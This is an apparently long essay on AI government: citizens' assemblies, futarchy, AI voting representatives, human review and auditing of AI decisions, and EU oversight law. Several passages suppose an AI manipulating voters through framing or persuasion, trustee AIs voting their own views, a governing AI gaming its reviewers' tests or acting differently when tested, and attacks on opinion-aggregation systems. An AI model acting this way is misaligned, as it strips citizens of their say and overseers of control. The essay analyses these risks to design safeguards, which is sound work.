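People often answer surveys with the first thing that comes into their heads. Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence first and discuss it with one another, sometimes for months. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion, and 64% of those who voted recommended making it lawful whatever the woman's reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Ireland's assembly mostly settled a question of values and left politicians and lawyers to work out the details.

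France did the reverse in 2019, when the government chose the aim and asked 150 citizens for the means. The aim was to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The citizens made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three, including a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres per hour. The speed limit was proposed as a means of cutting emissions, but people who objected to it mainly disagreed about how much drivers' time and freedom matter compared with the climate.

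Assemblies could settle a few large trade-offs each year, such as how much to spend on rural services, if an AI government had to follow their decisions. But one assembly is a small sample. Even if everyone invited took part, chance alone could move the result of a vote among 150 people by about eight percentage points in either direction, so a 55% majority might not reflect a majority in the country. An AI could cheaply organise five assemblies on the same question, and people could be more confident in the result if the assemblies agreed.

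AI could also help the members find common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, reads the opinions of a small group, drafts statements that the members might all accept, and revises them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Some of the statements may have been popular because they were vague, so an assembly that used such a machine should probably also have to divide up a budget.

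*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) calls for AI in politics to spread power instead of concentrating it. One of its examples is Comhairle, an open tool for public deliberation that the Scottish Parliament is helping to fund. An AI government that used such tools might hear from far more people than ministers do now, but power would spread only if what people said constrained the AI.

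### Voting on values and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter separation of ends and means, which he calls *futarchy*. Voters, through their elected representatives, define a measure of national welfare. The government then adopts the policies that traders in betting markets expect to raise that measure most.

Suppose the measure is a score out of 100, and someone proposes hiring more rural ambulance crews. Traders can buy a contract that pays £1 for each point of the score in ten years if the country hires the crews. A second contract pays the same if the country doesn't hire them. Once the country decides, everyone who traded the contract whose condition wasn't met gets their money back. If the first contract trades at £71 and the second at £70, traders expect the country to do better with the crews, so the country hires them.

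Under an AI government, AIs would probably do most of the trading, or one AI might make the forecasts itself. Either way, voters would have the very demanding task of deciding in advance how much ambulance waits count in the measure compared with clean rivers, leisure and everything else people care about. Traders would have no reason to protect anything that voters forgot to include. If the measure contained the average ambulance wait, for example, markets working as intended would lead the country to hire city crews.

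There is also a technical problem. If traders think the country is likely to hire the crews only when the economy is doing well, the first contract will cost more even if the crews make no difference. The country could find out what the crews achieve by occasionally tossing a coin to decide whether to hire them, but voters might not like that.

Futarchy could still be useful for narrower questions. If an assembly decided that no one should wait more than 25 minutes for an ambulance, a market or an AI could find the cheapest way to achieve it. *Democracy on Mars 3* describes futarchy's aim as separating voters' values from their beliefs about facts, and in a case like this the two are fairly separate.

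### Can an AI speak for one person?

A personal AI representative could answer thousands of detailed questions that no survey or welfare measure would cover. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes that these AIs vote on legislation, as in Alexander's "Parliament of Angels", and that each citizen decide how much freedom to give their own AI. People could then set aims in great detail, if their AIs represented them accurately.

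*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) distinguishes accuracy about individuals from accuracy about groups. Suppose 100 people are evenly divided on a new motorway, and the AIs voting for them misjudge 20 supporters and 20 opponents. The total is still exactly right, but 40 people's AIs have voted against their views. That would be good enough for an opinion poll, but those 40 people would have good reason to want another representative.

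Some of the evidence on individuals is encouraging. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from a set of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. AI models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a simple rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. That rule is fairly easy to beat, but the result shows that the models had learned something about people beyond which side they were on.

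In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemini to recommend a party to each of 6,022 people who had taken part in a German election survey. Just under 70% of its recommendations matched those of a standard method, which picks the party closest to a voter on the issues she cares about most. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since people also choose parties for other reasons. But small errors about the parties could matter a lot. If Gemini rated the conservative CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than experts do, it might recommend the far-right AfD to some CDU/CSU voters.

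One possible remedy is to have people check the AIs that represent them. Fell (2026) tried this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* with 12 people in Britain, who each helped design an AI to represent their views on household energy. They corrected its description of them, compared its answers with their own and asked for changes. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that it represented them well.

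In a separate check on new questions, some AIs agreed with their owners on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. The AIs' answers were more alike than the people's, and only the people ever chose the neutral option. When asked whether to allow slower charging of electric cars at times of low renewable generation, every AI that disagreed with its owner was in favour. No owner could have seen this pattern from their own AI's answers. Twelve people is a tiny sample, and people's views on unfamiliar subjects change anyway, so the study can't show how common such errors are. Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine", and the study does suggest that being satisfied with a representative is poor evidence of its accuracy.

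Another difficulty is deciding whether the AI should do what its owner says or what it thinks is good for her. Political theorists call a representative who does the first a *delegate* and one who does the second a *trustee*. An AI that votes as its owner would if she were cleverer and better informed is closer to a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using invented American voters and AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As a delegate, each model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how each option would affect her in the short and long term, and the researchers used these estimates to decide her vote.

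On questions where experts largely agree, trustees that gave more weight to the long term usually voted more as experts would. But on contested questions, such as immigration and the minimum wage, they moved towards what the model preferred when it wasn't representing anyone:

| Invented voters | Delegate votes that matched the model's own view | Trustee votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
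| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |

A Republican with a trustee of this kind might therefore have lost much of her vote to the model. The models are now old and the voters were fictional, so the exact numbers may not mean much. But the same thing could easily happen with a more capable model that has strong views, and it would be harder to spot because the model could make a better case that the vote was in her interest.

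Anthis and colleagues also tested AI representatives with 746 real people, who had to divide a budget among priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AIs, 6.9 when an AI joined it for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. They thought having a representative was about as fair as taking part themselves, though one person complained that the representative had been "steamrolled".

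In nearly 6,000 other discussions, all between AIs, a representative had more influence on the final budget if it was told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Representatives also had more influence if they stated preferences as numbers or spoke later, and those that used Claude Opus 5 had more than those that used other models. If a country used such a system to set its aims, people whose representatives used better AIs or were told to be less cooperative might get more of what they wanted. Random speaking orders and strict limits on message length would help. Everyone could also use the same model, but then whoever supplied it would have a lot of power.

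### Three people who can't agree

Suppose every representative is perfectly accurate. The AI still has to combine what people want. Ana lives in a city and thinks ambulances are more useful than a tax refund. Ben is a farmer who would rather have his money back than pay for city crews. Chloe mostly wants the refund, but if the money has to go on ambulances, she wants them where most people live. They rank the options like this:

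| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City crews | Rural crews | Refund |
| Ben | Rural crews | Refund | City crews |
| Chloe | Refund | City crews | Rural crews |

Ana and Chloe prefer city crews to rural crews. Ana and Ben prefer rural crews to a refund. But Ben and Chloe prefer a refund to city crews. Whatever the AI chooses, two of the three people would rather have something else, so it can't work out what to do just from knowing exactly what everyone wants.

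If the AI settles the matter with two votes, it can also choose the winner, even if nobody lies and every vote is fair, because whichever option it leaves out of the first vote will win the second. If it asks first about city and rural crews, city crews win and then lose to the refund. If it asks first about rural crews and the refund, rural crews win and then lose to city crews.

Such cycles aren't inevitable. If three people rank three options at random, a cycle occurs once in 18 times, and there can't be one if everyone judges the options on a single scale, such as how much to spend, and prefers options closer to their favourite amount. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem has no complete solution. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions:

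- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets her way.

The AI could ask people how strongly they feel, not just how they rank the options. If Ben would be desperate without rural crews and the others hardly care, that seems a good reason to hire the crews. But people can exaggerate, and it is hard to compare one person's "desperate" with another's.

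The Habermas Machine deals with the problem by predicting how each member would rank its draft statements and combining the rankings with a voting rule that picks a winner even when they produce a cycle. This is acceptable for choosing a statement, but other reasonable rules would sometimes pick a different winner. People who wanted to set an AI's aims would therefore also have to choose the rule, preferably before they knew whom it would favour.

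### The ruler's questions

An AI that asks people what they want can influence their answers just by choosing its words. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme, just as accurately, as one in which 400 would die, only 22% preferred it. An AI with records of millions of interviews would know in advance which answer each wording would produce.

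An AI ruler could also try to persuade people by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In the first experiments, people in Britain rated a political proposal out of 100, chatted with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. AI changed people's ratings by about 14 points on average, after allowing for changes among people who had chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, changed them by about 8 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't help significantly.

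The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from giving people more information. It wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what their partner said was inaccurate.

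The AI's effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. But a government could make a permanent decision the day after the conversation, or talk to people every week. The AIs in these experiments were also trying to persuade people, which a well-behaved government AI presumably wouldn't do. Still, a ruling AI might give someone 37 good reasons to prefer city crews and treat that as only explaining the facts.

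One idea from the debate about handoff is to keep a manipulation score for each person. For example, before a woman chose between two plans, her AI might suggest an essay and tell her that reading it would raise her score from 14.61 to 14.63, where anything below 50 counts as safe. The score would depend on things like how much AI thinking had gone into the essay, how much the AI had studied her, and how many essays it had to choose from. Choosing from a fixed list of ten million essays gives an AI much less freedom than writing one for her, though it could probably still find a persuasive essay for almost any conclusion.

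A score like this would make some kinds of manipulation easier to notice, but it might measure the wrong thing. The AIs that beat the debaters did so by producing many claims very quickly, and didn't need hundreds of hours of thinking about each person. A useful score would have to predict how much people's answers changed, and somebody other than the governing AI would have to calculate it.

Citizens and companies could manipulate the process too. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British experiment in deliberation to simulate attacks on AI systems that combine people's opinions. An attacker submits what looks like an ordinary opinion, but writes it so that the AI gives some views too much weight or leaves others out. It could be difficult to protect the AI from these attacks without letting it ignore citizens, because a passionate citizen and an attacker might both tell it that other people's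 views don't matter.

### What safeguards would have to show

People may change their minds after talking to an AI because it steered them, or because they learned something that should change their minds, such as that rural patients wait three times as long. A good safeguard would have to distinguish between the two, which is probably impossible in a single conversation but may be possible with large groups.

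Before asking the public to choose a plan, the governing AI could put its preferred plan on record with an independent body. That body would then divide several thousand people at random into three groups. The governing AI would brief the first group, an AI from another company the second, and human advocates for each plan the third. If the first group ended up much closer to the governing AI's preferred plan than the others, that would be a reason to distrust the governing AI's briefing, even if every sentence in it was true. The body could also word the same question differently for different groups. If the wording changed the result, that would suggest people hadn't yet decided.

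For a decision that would be hard to reverse, the body could ask the same people again six months later. Support that had fallen from 60% to 45% wouldn't be a good basis for closing every rural ambulance station. The delay would sometimes cause problems, so it would make sense to skip it for decisions that people could easily undo.

Personal representatives need a different test, in which owners answer new questions before they see their AIs' answers. The results should include the AIs' accuracy for Republicans, poor people and other groups, as well as their average accuracy. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) notes that some models have predicted the opinions of majorities better than those of minorities, though detailed information about each person seems to help.

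Finally, someone would have to show that the answers made a difference. Testers could give a copy of the AI invented answers from a public that cared far more about the countryside, and see whether it still recommended city crews. If it recommended them whatever people said, the interviews would give the public no real say. An AI that recognised the test might behave differently, so the testers should also look at real cases in which the public had changed its mind, and check whether the ambulances had moved.

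## Can people usefully check what AI rulers decide?

After voters tell an AI government to shorten rural ambulance waits, the AI still has to decide which calls are urgent, which crews to hire and whose complaint about a late ambulance is justified. In democracies today, people check many decisions like these. Judges and appeal panels reconsider individual cases, juries decide whether prosecutors have proved their case, inspectors make visits, auditors read samples of files and ombudsmen investigate complaints.

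An AI government could keep all of these jobs. But if the AI is usually right, people who check its decisions one by one can easily make them worse, so the jobs need another purpose or a better way of checking.

### What is a reviewer for?

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes lawmakers for often adding a person to an automated decision without working out what that person should do. It defines a "human in the loop" as someone involved in one particular decision. It lists nine purposes that such a person might serve, and the last column of the table below is a guess at what would happen to each if the AI were the better judge.

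| Purpose | Example | If the AI is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | A caseworker notices that the system has confused two sisters | Survives only if she can tell which decisions are wrong |
| Taking over in a breakdown | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot fails | Survives if she still has the skill |
| Giving reasons | A judge explains the length of a sentence | Mostly passes to the AI |
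| Respecting dignity | A claimant tells her story to another person | Survives for people who want it |
| Bearing responsibility | A doctor answers for a diagnosis | Survives only if she could have decided otherwise |
| Showing that somebody did something | An official initials each file | For show |
| Slowing things down | A person has to approve each trade on a stock exchange | Survives |
| Protecting jobs | A profession insists that AI may only assist its members | Survives, but isn't a check |
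| Connecting people with the system | A clerk helps a claimant to use it | Survives for people who need help |

Correcting errors includes adapting a decision to unusual circumstances. In one of Crootof and colleagues' examples, a system calculates a treatment's risk assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, but her doctor knows that she is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. People will probably still notice facts like this even if AI reasons much better than they do. But the doctor could tell the AI and let it recalculate, which is safer than replacing its estimate with her own.

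Dignity is probably the best reason to let a person make a decision that an AI would make better. A piece on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what a penalty means, such as the boredom and violence of prison. It adds, citing the American case *Morgan v. United States*, that whoever hears a case must also decide it. This could harm the person it is meant to respect. An innocent man imprisoned because a sympathetic judge misread the evidence would probably have preferred a less sympathetic decision-maker who read it correctly.

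Claimants could choose whether a person or the AI decided their case, at least where nobody else would suffer from a mistake. In other cases, a person could hear the claimant and tell the AI anything it had missed. The Jotwell piece rejects this second arrangement because it reduces people to gathering data for more authoritative machines. But the arrangement may be a reasonable compromise for someone whose disability payment depends on the decision.

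Giving reasons is harder to defend as a human job. A judge who explains a sentence that an AI chose is guessing, unless she knows how the AI chose it. Crootof and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human explanation might therefore increase public acceptance, unfortunately even if the explanation was wrong.

Requiring a person's approval slows decisions down, which can be useful whether the person or the AI is the better judge. If a magistrate had to sign every order to cut off a town's electricity, this would limit how many towns could lose power in an hour, even if she understood little of the reasoning. The delay helps only if someone uses it, for instance to ring the local hospital. But unless she could really refuse to sign, she would be a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for decisions she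 has little control over.

### What happens when people overrule machines

Most laws that require human review seem intended to correct errors, and the evidence that people can do this is discouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 relied on human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could provide the oversight described in any of these documents.

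People often defer to automated advice, but when they reject it, they tend to reject advice they should have followed. Police in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system thought it was right three times as often as it was. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode software's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception, and overrode many of their system's mistakes. But Green worries that a weak human check is worse than none, because it makes officials feel safe adopting a bad system.

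*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well they did together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

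The average hides a large difference between two kinds of experiment. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. A set of experiments with the same design illustrates this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
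| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust an AI's answers. People who can't distinguish fake hotel reviews from real ones, for example, also can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. An AI government would by assumption be better than the people checking it at nearly everything, so they would have the same difficulty with most of its decisions.

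Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers generative AI, which writes text and makes images. It found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This loss isn't clearly larger than in the older studies, but there's no sign that better AI has made people better at supervising it.

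Training doesn't seem to stop people from accepting AI's mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85%. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, so they must have accepted some of the errors. The trial was small, but the doctors knew that AI makes mistakes.

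Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help more than asking the person to check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the two handled different parts of a task, although they warn that this doesn't show what caused the improvement. For a benefits appeal, a person might visit the claimant's home to find out what she can and can't do, while the AI works out what the rules entitle her to.

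The design of the system matters too. Crootof and colleagues describe how the American destroyer John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, which allowed one crew member to take over the steering from another without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. How well an appeal panel worked under an AI government would also depend on what its screen showed, how many cases it had to finish and what its members had learned about the AI.

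Reviewers can still be very useful when a system is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people never checked, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still awful. But with so many false accusations, even a careless reviewer would probably have done more good than harm.

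### When review adds mistakes

Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 2,000 (2%) wrong. Reviewers then reconsider every claim. They correct half of the errors, or 1,000, but wrongly overturn 3% of the 98,000 correct decisions, or 2,940, so wrong decisions rise from 2,000 to 3,940. The reviewers might not notice, since each could remember real mistakes she had corrected.

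Call the AI's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that reviewers correct *c*, and the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn *w*. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0294, so review does harm. The same reviewers would help if the AI got more than about 5.7% of claims wrong. If the AI improved to one error in 1,000, they would help only if they wrongly overturned fewer than about one in 2,000 correct decisions. Hardly any human institution is that careful. So as an AI improves, review can start to cause more mistakes than it fixes, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

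One way to improve the result with the same people is to require a second reviewer to agree before anyone overturns a decision. If the two make their mistakes independently, together they will correct only a quarter of the errors, but they will wrongly overturn fewer than one correct decision in 1,000. The second reviewer would need to read only the 3,940 claims the first wanted to change. In practice their mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because a misleading letter in the file might fool both.

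Another way is to review only cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Appeals do this, because people who know that a decision is wrong have more reason to complain. Suppose 5,000 claimants appeal, and the AI was wrong in 1,000 of those cases. A panel with the same abilities would correct 500 errors and make 120 new ones.

| Method | Claims that reviewers read | Wrong decisions afterwards |
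|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 2,000 |
| One reviewer for every claim | 100,000 | 3,940 |
| A second reviewer must agree to any change | 100,000, and 3,940 of them twice | about 1,590 |
| Appeals only | 5,000 | 1,620 |

Appeals therefore do almost as well as the double check, with about a twentieth of the work. Disputed cases may be harder than average, which would make the panel less accurate. Appeals also miss people who don't complain, and Green points out that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for a review. An ombudsman who went looking for those people could do more good than another reviewer.

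The rule counts all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose the 100,000 decisions are deportation orders, and reviewers can cancel an order but not issue one. They would save 1,000 people from wrongful deportation and let 2,940 people stay who should have been deported. The review is worth having if wrongly deporting someone is at least three times as bad as wrongly letting someone stay, and most people would probably say it is. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. By his standard, a jury that could only acquit might be worth keeping even if the AI was considerably better at judging guilt.

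To use the rule, a government would have to know how good its reviewers are. It could test them by mixing some cases with known answers into their work. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by digitally adding guns to some X-ray images of bags. Somebody other than the governing AI would have to choose the test cases, because otherwise the AI could choose ones that made its reviewers look incompetent and then propose abolishing them.

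### Reading 3,000 files instead of 100,000

Auditors have a different aim from reviewers. They read a random sample of decisions to find out what is going wrong so that someone can change the system, and they don't need to find every victim themselves.

Suppose an AI makes a particular mistake once in every 1,000 decisions, such as treating a foster child as a lodger and reducing the family's benefit. A random sample of 3,000 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, because the chance of including none is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the failure rate, so a mistake that happens once in 10,000 decisions would need a sample of about 30,000.

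The size of the sample hardly depends on how many decisions the government makes. If a file takes half an hour to read and each citizen serves for one 35-hour week, the numbers look like this:

| Decisions a year | People needed to read every file | People needed to read 3,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 1,430 | 43 |
| 100 million | about 1.4 million | 43 |

Reading every decision of a large government would require something like national service, while auditing one kind of decision would need about as many people as a few juries. A country could audit 200 kinds of decision separately with fewer than 9,000 people a year, so useful checking doesn't seem to require most citizens to take part.

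False alarms also do less damage in an audit. Auditors who wrongly object to 3% of correct decisions will object to about 90 of the 3,000. If they were reviewers, those 90 people would get the wrong result, but an auditor's objection only starts an inquiry, and a second look should settle most of these. When auditors do find a real failure, an independent AI could quickly search all the other files for the same mistake.

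All this assumes that auditors recognise a failure when they see it. If they recognise it half the time, their chance of finding it in 3,000 files falls from 95% to 78%. If they recognise it one time in ten, the chance is 26%, and they would need to check about 30,000 files to get back to 95%. If they can't recognise it at all, checking more files won't help them find it.

*AutoAnalysis* is a small example of the method, because AI agents did nearly all the work. They screened 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each of three stages. If the agents had made a serious mistake in one of every 50 papers, a sample of 30 would have had a better than even chance of including none of those mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues regard their checks only as a sanity check. They also had an AI from a different family of models check random samples,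 but they note that different models may make similar errors.

Auditors of a governing AI would need to choose which files to check after the AI had made its decisions, so that it couldn't take special care with those files. They would also need extra files on people in small groups, because a failure that affected every Welsh-speaking widow might be far too rare nationally to appear in a sample of 3,000. Sampling doesn't work for decisions that a government makes only once or twice in a generation, such as whether to sign a peace treaty, so somebody has to examine each of those before it takes effect.

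### Would people recognise a bad decision?

If a benefits system confuses two sisters, anyone can see the mistake by comparing their files. It is much less clear that people could recognise a bad interest-rate decision by an AI that understood the economy far better than any economist.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. Nobody needed to mention this "cognitive comparability" because it always held. A patient reader can follow a 200-page court judgment, for example, because she thinks in much the same way as the judge.

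Rost distinguishes two ways an AI's reasoning might be hidden. It is *opaque* if people lack the means to see it, as with COMPAS, a program used in American sentencing whose developer kept its method secret. It is *incomprehensible* if people could inspect every step and still not follow it. Better tools or a court order might reveal opaque reasoning, but they wouldn't help people follow incomprehensible reasoning.

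Incomprehensible reasoning would also affect several checks at once. Rost expects the checks on an AI far beyond its overseers to weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge how well the AI is doing. With a central bank, weakness in one check needn't spread to the others. The bank can be vague about its reasons and still have to answer to a parliamentary committee, and the government can replace the bank's governor. But if a court and an audit office both failed because they couldn't judge the AI's performance, adding an ombudsman wouldn't help much. Looking only at results might not be enough either, because the AI could be the only one able to tell whether the official measures of success still captured what people cared about.

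This may be too pessimistic about decisions that people can check but couldn't have made. A bridge inspector can measure whether a bridge is sagging even if she couldn't have designed it, and a mathematician can check many proofs she would never have found. An AI that had no part in the decision might also help auditors by pointing to the one false statement in a long report, which a person could then check. Rost allows that engineers might solve the problem if the AI's reasoning turns out to be merely opaque. He also suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

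That limit seems sensible, but it would exclude much of what governments do. People can see whether ambulances arrive sooner and whether pensioners receive the right amount, but not whether a treaty prevented a war. For a decision like signing a treaty, an inspector could check whether the AI had its facts right and whether officials carried out its orders, but perhaps not whether the decision was wise.

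In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) reach a similar limit by asking when it is rational to let somebody else decide. People trust financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advisers know more about investments, but they trust them only with investment decisions. The paper proves that a rational person would hand over every possible decision only if she thought the AI's values almost perfectly matched her own, while handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational with a much worse match. The proof concerns idealised agents who always maximise expected value, and real AI systems may not behave like that. It still suggests that auditors should approve an AI for one kind of decision at a time, since an excellent record on parking fines is little evidence of how it would command an army.

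They add that a more capable AI may also face different decisions. It might have options that no person had, such as a very effective way to manipulate voters, and the files from its earlier work would not show how it handles them.

### Dog handlers

One proposal would let people supervise AI systems they don't understand. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI to a military dog. A handler can't explain what goes on in the dog's brain, but after years together he often knows when it is about to misbehave. Pet owners may also trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would. Wood thinks such trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency, and that people who oversee AI in war or medicine should think of themselves as its handlers rather than its users.

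Handlers would instead start work while engineers were training the AI, so they would see what data it learned from and which mistakes it made. They would also try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to "take off the leash", and they would help repair and retrain it when something went wrong. Wood also holds them responsible for what the AI does, much as a dog's handler is responsible for a bite.

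Wood doesn't discuss government, but a benefits office could adapt the idea. Its inspectors might spend several months testing the AI with awkward invented claims, such as one from a fisherman who is paid partly in fish or from twins who share a bank account, and learning which ones it gets wrong. They would probably notice more in an audit than people who had never seen the system fail. Citizens who served for a week couldn't get this experience, so an audit might need permanent inspectors to brief them. The inspectors would then have a lot of influence over what the citizens noticed.

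The comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Wood acknowledges. A networked AI's mistake, unlike a dog's, can spread to every machine that runs it. People can also get too attached to machines. One American soldier, in tears, brought a damaged bomb-disposal robot to the repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. An inspector who had worked with a friendly AI for ten years might be reluctant to report it.

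A more serious difference is that handlers are cleverer than their dogs. A dog doesn't study what makes its handler suspicious, and it can't talk him out of his suspicions. An inspector who lost every argument with the AI might eventually give up, as the Oversight Committee does in *AI 2027*.

People also need practice with clear results to develop reliable intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted only where events follow regular patterns and people find out fairly soon whether they were right. A dog handler finds out within minutes. An inspector of benefit decisions might find out within months, if claimants appeal. Someone supervising an AI's climate policy could retire before finding out whether her intuition was right, and the AI might have changed many times by then. Handlers would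 therefore be most useful for the same kinds of decision that auditors can check.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many that public bodies use to decide on benefits, asylum applications and police matters. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires the organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

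When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Either person can block the match, so this rule works in the opposite direction to the second reviewer in the benefits example. With the same reviewers and 100,000 cases, it would stop about 1,500 of the 2,000 wrong matches and nearly 5,800 correct ones. The rule makes sense if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed match.

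These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 would only partly cover an AI government. The Act's list mostly concerns decisions about individuals, so it probably wouldn't include an AI that set tax rates or chose which hospitals to close. The Act also exempts military systems. The supplier of an AI that nobody could understand might be unable to meet the requirement that overseers understand its limitations. Read literally, the Act would then bar such an AI from courts and benefit offices but allow it to write the budget.

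Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to show that oversight improves decisions. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate people in the loop. Green would require a public body to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, along with evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works, and to get public approval before starting. That seems a better rule, as long as the body has to repeat the tests whenever the AI changes. Article 14 doesn't appear to require a person to review every decision, so a ministry whose reviewers failed the tests could perhaps move them to appeals and audits and still obey the law.

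## Could people take government back from AI?

If auditors find that an AI government keeps making the same serious mistake and nobody can correct it, people may want to take back the decisions it gets wrong. They could do so only if the AI let them or couldn't stop them, and if enough people still knew how to make those decisions.

### Reasons for a handback

An AI might also return decisions to people without having failed. A temporary AI government would do so once it had met its goals, or sooner if it concluded that people had not consented to the handoff or that the emergency had never been as bad as they feared.

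An AI could also reach a point where it can't promise that it will keep behaving well. Suppose it has governed well for ten years in a world much like today's, and new technology is about to change that world completely. If an honest AI couldn't establish that it would still behave well in the new conditions, it would say so and step back.

A stranger possibility is that an AI gives up power voluntarily. It might discover that its values were wrong in some way but still be honest enough to report this and resign, or it might notice bad values spreading among other AIs and resign before it picked them up.

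An AI that had finished its job could announce its departure years ahead and train its successors, but one that hackers had broken into might have to stop without warning. In either case, parliaments, courts and ministries would have to take over, so it would be foolish to dismantle them after a handoff to AI.

### Ministries that survive on paper

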